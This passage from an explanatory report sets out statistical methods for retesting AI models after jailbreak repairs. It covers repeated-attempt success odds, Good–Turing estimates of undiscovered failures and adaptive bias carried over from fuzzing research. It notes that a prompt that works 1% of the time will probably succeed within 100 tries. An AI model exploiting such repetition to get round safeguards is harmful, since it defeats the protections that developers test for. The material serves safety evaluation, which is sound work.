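The retest also needs prompts that played no part in the repair, since a filter will usually block the examples it was trained on. If the first retest finds failures, the company will probably make another repair and test again, which gives it several chances to pass by luck. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a round of 300 tests has a 22% chance of finding no failures. Over five such rounds, with repairs that change nothing, there is a 72% chance that at least one round finds no failures, so the company should report every round.

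Running the original and repaired models on the same new prompts makes the comparison more precise. Miller recommends this pairing because some questions are hard for both models, and pairing cancels out part of that shared difficulty. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them. Some of the prompts should be harmless, to show whether the repaired model now refuses too much.

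A limit of 1% may still be too high for a jailbreak. If a prompt works 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So the company should base the number of retests on the failure rate it is willing to accept, rather than on convenience.

### Estimating what the search has not found

A developer also has to decide when to stop looking for new failures. Researchers have studied this decision closely in fuzzing, which automatically tests a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme treats testing as a search for new species and suggests estimating the chance that the next input reaches something new, such as code that no earlier test reached. That chance is an upper limit on the residual risk, the chance that the next input exposes a new bug.

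Good–Turing, the standard method, estimates the chance that the next test will find a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 random conversations contain 12 kinds of failure and five of those appear only once, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 0.5%. Seeing many kinds only once suggests that many others haven't appeared yet.

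This works for independent random tests, but most modern fuzzers are guided by their earlier results. They keep inputs that reached new code and make small changes to them, so the chance of finding a particular bug grows as the search continues. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias and reports that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk of a guided search. An engineer who stops once the estimate falls below the allowed risk might need to search orders of magnitude longer.

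Follow-up testing of a jailbreak has the same problem, because testers build on whatever worked before. After 1,000 tests around one jailbreak, they may have seen the same two kinds of failure hundreds of times and no other kind exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate would then be zero, which means at most that more tests of the same sort are unlikely to find anything new. A tester or attacker with a different technique could still succeed immediately. A guided search can therefore give a developer a failure rate that is too high for the system as a whole and an estimate of undiscovered failures that is too low.

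Dependent observations can cause the opposite error. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a program in which the 100th test is the first to enter a long branch of the code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The older estimate divides this number by the number of tests, which gives 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, waiting for the older estimate to fall below a threshold wasted about seven times as much testing time as waiting for theirs. AI testers can apply the same idea by counting each agent run once, even if the agent broke several rules during it.

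*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests developing corrections for adaptive bias like those used in adaptive cluster sampling, and measuring the bias during the search by comparing predictions with results. An AI developer could predict how many new distinct failures the next 200 tests will find, then check. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues correct for the bias by shuffling short stretches of a guided search so that each resembles a random one. They then use many such stretches to predict future discoveries. For four of five programs, their predictions had at most a tenth of the error of an existing method.

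Another approach is to run a random search for comparison. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan to run guided and unguided fuzzers from the same starting inputs. It defines the adaptive bias at each step as the number of new code elements the guided fuzzer finds with its next input, minus the number the unguided one finds. The researchers will also test a proposed rule for stopping when the number of elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The plan contains no results yet.

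For an AI developer, the random group already provides this comparison. The company can stop following up an incident when the failure rate in the outermost ring falls below the threshold for widening, but it should use the random group to judge what failures remain in the system. If 3,000 random conversations contain no failures except those with known causes, failures with other causes probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. This estimate applies only to the current model and the way people currently use it, so the company would need a new random sample if either changed.
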